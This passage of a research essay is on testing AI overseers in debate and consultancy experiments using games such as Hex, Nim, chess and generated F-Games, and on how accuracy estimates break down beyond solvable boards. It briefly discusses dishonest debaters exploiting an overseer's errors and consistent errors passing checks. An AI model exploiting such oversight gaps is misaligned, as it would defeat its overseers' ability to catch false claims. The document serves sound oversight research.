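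The experimenter can also measure accuracy only on positions where the engines agree. Suppose two engines agree on 900 of 1,000 positions, and the overseer matches their answer on 765 of those, or 85%. The disputed positions are probably harder, so 85% may be too high for the whole set. If the agreed labels are right, the overseer's accuracy on all 1,000 must lie between 76.5% and 86.5%, depending on how many of the other 100 it judged correctly. This range does not allow for mistakes that both engines share. If up to 2.6% of the agreed labels could be wrong, about 23 of the overseer's answers could be scored wrongly, and the range widens to between about 74% and 89%.

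## Carrying an oversight result past the last solved board

An engine can replace the solver on a large board, but its errors then get mixed up with the overseer's. Experimenters can study boards that nobody can solve in several other ways. Each replaces the missing answers with an assumption, which the experimenter can often test on boards that have a solver.

### Predicting a board before solving it

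One design treats a solved board as if it were unsolved. In Hex, the experimenter measures an overseer's accuracy on boards from 4×4 to 7×7, fits a curve, and records its predictions for 8×8 and 9×9 before running the solver on positions from those two *held-out* sizes. Jones tested predictions of playing strength in a similar way, but did not fix the formula in advance.

Everything except the size of the board has to stay comparable. Eight plies of debate fill half of a 4×4 board but only a tenth of a 9×9 board, so the experimenter has to choose either the number of plies or the share of the board they fill, and hold it constant across board sizes. The same choice applies to how full the board is when the overseer sees it.

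The figures below are invented. On each board, the overseer judges 1,000 claims after a short debate, and half of the claims are true.

| Board | Accuracy used for the fit | Straight-line fit | Accuracy revealed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 94% | 94.1% | – |
| 5×5 | 92% | 91.7% | – |
| 6×6 | 89% | 89.3% | – |
| 7×7 | 87% | 86.9% | – |
| 8×8 | – | 84.5% | 84% |
| 9×9 | – | 82.1% | 74% |

The line is within 0.3 percentage points of all four measurements. If the trend continues, chance alone should move the results no more than about 3 points from the prediction on 8×8 and 4 points on 9×9. The 8×8 result is well inside that margin, but the 9×9 result is 8 points below the prediction.

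The agent could be the cause. By the formula that Jones fitted, an agent trained with $10^{16}$ operations plays perfectly on every board up to 8×8 but falls 110 Elo short on 9×9. Suppose the honest side never throws away a won position on the smaller boards, but does so in a share $e$ of debates on 9×9. If the overseer reads the final position correctly with probability $a$ and bases its verdict on that, its accuracy on the original claim follows the same formula as a score from a faulty answer key:

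$$a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

With $a=82\%$ and $e=1/8$, this gives 74%. A curve fitted to the overseer's accuracy on the four small boards could not have predicted the drop, because $e$ was zero on all four. On still larger boards, $e$ could rise to one half, and the overseer would then score 50% however well it read the board.

A solver can measure $a$ and $e$ separately, so the experimenter can predict each with its own curve. The curve for $e$ is useful only if the agent is weak enough to make mistakes on small boards too. Alternatively, the experimenter can give the agent about seven times as much training compute for each added row, which should keep its play close to perfect according to Jones's formula.

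Another problem is that different curves can fit the same data. The overseer's accuracy might fall by a fixed number of points with each row, or its lead over guessing might shrink by about 6% with each row. The shrinking-lead curve is within 0.4 points of the four measurements. It predicts 83% accuracy on 9×9, and the fixed-drop line predicts 82%, so the held-out result could not show which is right. On 19×19 they predict 68% and 58%. If a curve fitted up to 7×7 gets 9×9 right, it has been tested two rows beyond its data, and the usual 11×11 board is two rows beyond 9×9. That gives some support for a prediction on 11×11, but very little for one on 19×19.

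In Nim, good results on small boards have not carried over to larger ones. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim with different numbers of heaps. The agents did well on very small boards but never became proficient with ten or more heaps. On larger boards, the network's estimates of who was winning were no better than guesses.

In Nim, the player to move loses if every column has an even number of ones when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11, which puts two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Adding or removing a single counter can reverse the result, and neural networks have trouble learning such odd-or-even rules from examples. On a small board, an agent can use memory and a short search instead of learning the rule. An overseer's accuracy on small Hex boards could depend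 on similar shortcuts and fall on larger boards where those shortcuts stop working.

### Late positions on a large board

On an 11×11 Hex board, a solver can solve positions near the end of the game but not the opening. The experimenter has two agents play complete games, then works backwards from the end of each game, solving every position until the solver runs out of time. The overseer judges claims about the solved positions, and the experimenter plots the overseer's accuracy against the number of empty cells. Extending the curve towards an empty board gives an estimate of the overseer's accuracy on earlier positions.

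This gives exact answers on the board the experimenter cares about. But it assumes that early positions are like late ones and only somewhat harder, when late positions can be much easier. In the Go endgames that Husna and Müller studied, KataGo made far fewer mistakes in positions from perfect games than in the original problems, partly because fewer points remain in dispute as a game goes on. Husna and Müller suggest making harder tests by following lines of play in which few moves keep the win, and an experimenter could choose late Hex positions the same way.

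Haque and colleagues sorted chess endgame positions by *decision depth*, which is the number of plies to checkmate in a won position and the length of the longest forced loss that a mistake would allow in a drawn one. In endings with a queen against a rook, Leela Chess Zero's strong network made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.6 million positions. A search of 400 simulations reduced that to 46 and corrected every mistake at shallow depths, however often the network alone went wrong there. Accuracy at shallow depths is therefore evidence that a player can search a short way ahead, but little evidence of its judgment when the outcome is too far ahead to search.

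The amount of material left on the board is also a poor measure of difficulty. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested both programs' networks without search in endings with three to five pieces, counting the kings. Stockfish's network made mistakes in 3.56% of won four-piece positions with a rook against a pawn, but in only 0.26% of won five-piece positions with a queen and a rook against a pawn. In Hex, a position with 60 empty cells may be trivial if one player already has a virtual connection, so a curve plotted against the number of empty cells could mix easy and hard positions.

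The solver also introduces a bias, because it finishes easy positions first. If the experimenter drops every position that takes more than an hour, the remaining positions skew toward easy ones, even among positions with the same number of empty cells. This also affects held-out tests on 9×9, since some 9×9 positions take days to solve.

The experimenter can estimate the size of this bias on 7×7, where the solver finishes nearly everything, by imposing an artificial limit of, say, one second and comparing the overseer's accuracy on positions solved within the limit with its accuracy on the rest. The overseer will not necessarily be more accurate on the positions solved quickly. A small network might do better on those the solver doesn't solve in time, like the Connect Four networks in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*.

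Late positions also leave less room for debate. If only 16 cells are empty, a 16-ply debate always ends the game, and the overseer only has to see who won. Debates from late positions therefore have to be shorter, which makes their results harder to compare with those from earlier positions.

### Games with the answers built in

Instead of solving a game, an experimenter can build one whose values are known from the start. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025), in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*, do this with *F-Games*, artificial game trees that a program generates from the starting position down. It first chooses the value $v$ of the starting position, from the viewpoint of the player to move. It then fills in the positions one move later:

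1. It picks one move at random and gives the resulting position the value $-v$ for the opponent, so this move achieves $v$.
2. It draws the values of the other positions at random, but only from values of at least $-v$, so no other move does better.
3. It repeats the process for each new position until the tree is deep enough.

Take a tree with two moves per position and two plies, and let the starting position be a draw, so $v=0$. The program picks Left to keep that value, and Left is therefore worth 0 to the second player. Right can be worth 0 or 1 to the second player, and the program draws 1, so Right is a losing mistake. It then fills in the endings:

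| First move | Value to the second player | Reply | Result for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | first | 0 (inherited) |
| Left | 0 | second | 1 (drawn from 0 and 1) |
| Right | 1 | first | −1 (inherited) |
| Right | 1 | second | 0 (drawn from −1, 0 and 1) |

Working backwards from the four endings gives the same values. After Left, the second player's best reply draws, and after Right, the second player wins with the first reply.

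An older way to make random games was to give every ending an independent random result and work backwards. As Boige and colleagues explain, deep trees of this kind almost all have the same value at the start, so they are poor tests. In real games, a winning position usually has many wins below it. F-Games imitate this by making each position's value limit the values of the positions that follow.

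The experimenter can also adjust the difficulty. In win-or-loss games with ten moves per position, the work for a simple solver grows by a factor of about 3.2 per ply in the easiest F-Games and 6.1 in the hardest. The proportion of wins and losses that the program samples determines where a game falls in this range.

F-Games have known exact values at any size. The values after a move depend only on the value before it, so a program can generate each position when a player reaches it. If the program derives its random choices from the sequence of moves, the same sequence always leads to the same value. Two agents could debate in a tree 200 plies deep, and the experimenter would know the exact value after every move without searching the tree. The agents could not work out such a tree themselves, so the experimenter would have to give them the values, with errors added at a chosen rate.

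The drawback of the F-Games that Boige and colleagues used in 2026 is that there is no board to look at. The network's only input was the list of moves played so far. A Hex player can spot a bridge in an unfamiliar position, but an overseer told only "left, right, right" has no such pattern to recognise. It could do little more than guess from base rates, unless the experimenter also showed it a rough estimate for each position.

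Experiments on F-Games with estimates of known accuracy could show how debate length affects the verdict, or when a dishonest debater can exploit the overseer's errors. But they test the protocol's logic, not whether an overseer can follow an argument about a position. The game trees are also very regular. In the 2025 version, every position has the same number of moves and every game has the same length. Boige and colleagues do not claim that F-Games behave like real games.

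Nim has a visible board and exact values at every size, because the binary rule is quick to apply. Zhou and Riis point out that covering a small part of a Nim position can remove all information about who is winning, whereas part of a chess or Go board still gives some indication. An overseer has almost no basis for judging a Nim position unless it knows the rule, as some language models seem to, in which case it needs no help.

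### Matches without exact values

Without a solver, an experimenter can still find out which of two players gets better results. Boige and colleagues did this for Othello and 9×9 Go, using the AlphaZero agents published with the program MiniZero as opponents. They started from all 54 Othello positions possible after three plies and all 81 Go positions possible after the first stone, and played each opening twice with the sides exchanged so that neither player gained from a favourable start. This gave 108 Othello games and 162 Go games for each trained network at each stage of training they tested.

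MiniZero improved when it used their network's value estimates in place of its own. It kept its own move probabilities and its budget of 200 simulations per move, so their network's estimates must have been more useful to its search.

An oversight experiment could use the same idea and vary only the help a weak player receives. The player chooses between two moves that rival agents recommend, after a debate in some games and consultancy in others. A fixed program then finishes the game for both sides. If the moves chosen after debates win more often, debate helped the player choose better than consultancy did.

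This assumes that the program exploits bad moves. Suppose debate prevents ten losing choices in every 100 games, but the program would have exploited only six of them. The player then wins only six more games, because avoiding the other four mistakes gains nothing against this program, and the experimenter cannot tell whether debate prevented six mistakes or ten. Two copies of the same program will score about even against each other whether they play perfectly or terribly.

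The lack of an absolute measure matters even more for oversight than for comparing programs, because match results do not measure the share of false claims the overseer caught. An experimenter could at least run the matches on Connect Four first and check whether they rank the protocols in the same order as the solver does.

### Catching contradictions

Consistency checks, such as rotating a Hex board and asking for a second verdict, can find errors even when the correct answer is unknown. If the two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

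*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tried four such checks on Leela Chess Zero, whose evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Each compares two positions that should have the same value:

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Differ by more than 0.25 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
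| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Contradictions were rare but sometimes very large. In one case, rotating or reflecting the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse, found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling.

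The same checks work on overseers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models from that year to evaluate pairs of equivalent chess positions. No model gave the two positions evaluations within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of the 500 rotated pairs. Across all six models, 1,324 answers wrongly described a rotated position as illegal or impossible, most often because the model mistakenly identified a second king. A model that misreads rotated boards this badly is not ready to judge debates about them.

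More consistent models tended to be more accurate in these tests. Excluding rotation, the two measures ranked the models in the same order, except that GPT-5.1 was the most consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most accurate. But average differences can mislead if a model skips hard positions. Kimi K2 Turbo had the smallest average difference on mirrored pairs but gave fewer than two answers on 109 of the 500. It was consistent on 71% of all 500 pairs, compared with 76% for DeepSeek Chat. Experimenters should therefore report the share of all pairs that an overseer judged consistently.

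Passing any number of checks does not prove that the judgments are correct. A program that calls every position a draw would pass all four chess checks. A network can also be designed to pass a check. For Connect Four and Hex, Boige and colleagues fed each position and its symmetric version to the network and averaged the two estimates, so both versions always get the same estimate, even when it is wrong.

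Checks that compare different positions are harder to pass by accident. In Hex, an extra black stone can never hurt Black, so an overseer who thinks Black is winning must still think so after the experimenter adds one. An overseer who says the player to move is winning must also accept that at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses. If an overseer's verdicts obeyed this last rule in every position, including finished games, they would all be correct. But checking every position amounts to solving the game, so on a board too large to solve, the experimenter can check only a sample and will miss errors that are consistent with one another.

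A solved board can show how many errors consistency checks miss. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) used an adversarial strategy to steer games towards positions that AlphaZero had probably overlooked in training, and found over 50,000 Connect Four positions with large prediction errors. An experimenter could run the checks on positions like these and count how many errors they catch.

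The same comparison gives a rough estimate for larger boards. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer is wrong about 10% of 7×7 Hex positions and gives contradictory verdicts on 4% of pairs made up of a position and its rotation. On 11×11 it contradicts itself on 6% of pairs. Its error rate there is at least 3%, since one of the two verdicts in each contradictory pair is wrong. If errors and contradictions rise in proportion, the true rate is about 15%. That estimate would be too low if, on the larger board, a greater share of the overseer's mistakes were repeated when the position was rotated.

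### Choosing between the designs

The five designs answer different questions, and each can go wrong without any warning in its own results.

| Design | What it measures | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out sizes | how well small boards predict accuracy on larger solved ones | the trend continues on unsolved boards | a new source of error appears at a larger size |
| Late positions | exact accuracy near the end of games on the large board | earlier positions make similar demands | the solver finishes the easy positions first |
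| Built-in values | exact accuracy in artificial games of any size | the protocol works the same way on a real board | the overseer has no board to read |
| Matches | whether one kind of help leads to better results than another | the opponent punishes mistakes | mistakes that both sides miss cost nothing |
| Consistency checks | contradictions between verdicts | the overseer's errors vary between related positions | consistent errors pass |

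Held-out sizes are the best starting point for an oversight experiment because they directly test a prediction of the overseer's accuracy. Late positions can then extend the test to a board that nobody has solved. The experimenter fits a curve relating the overseer's accuracy to board size and solver time on boards up to 9×9, then uses it to predict accuracy on late 11×11 positions before solving them. If that prediction fails, the experimenter has no reason to trust the curve for the opening. If it succeeds, applying the curve to the opening is still an extrapolation, but the experimenter can run consistency checks there. A much higher rate of contradictions in the opening than in the late positions would be evidence that the curve is too optimistic.
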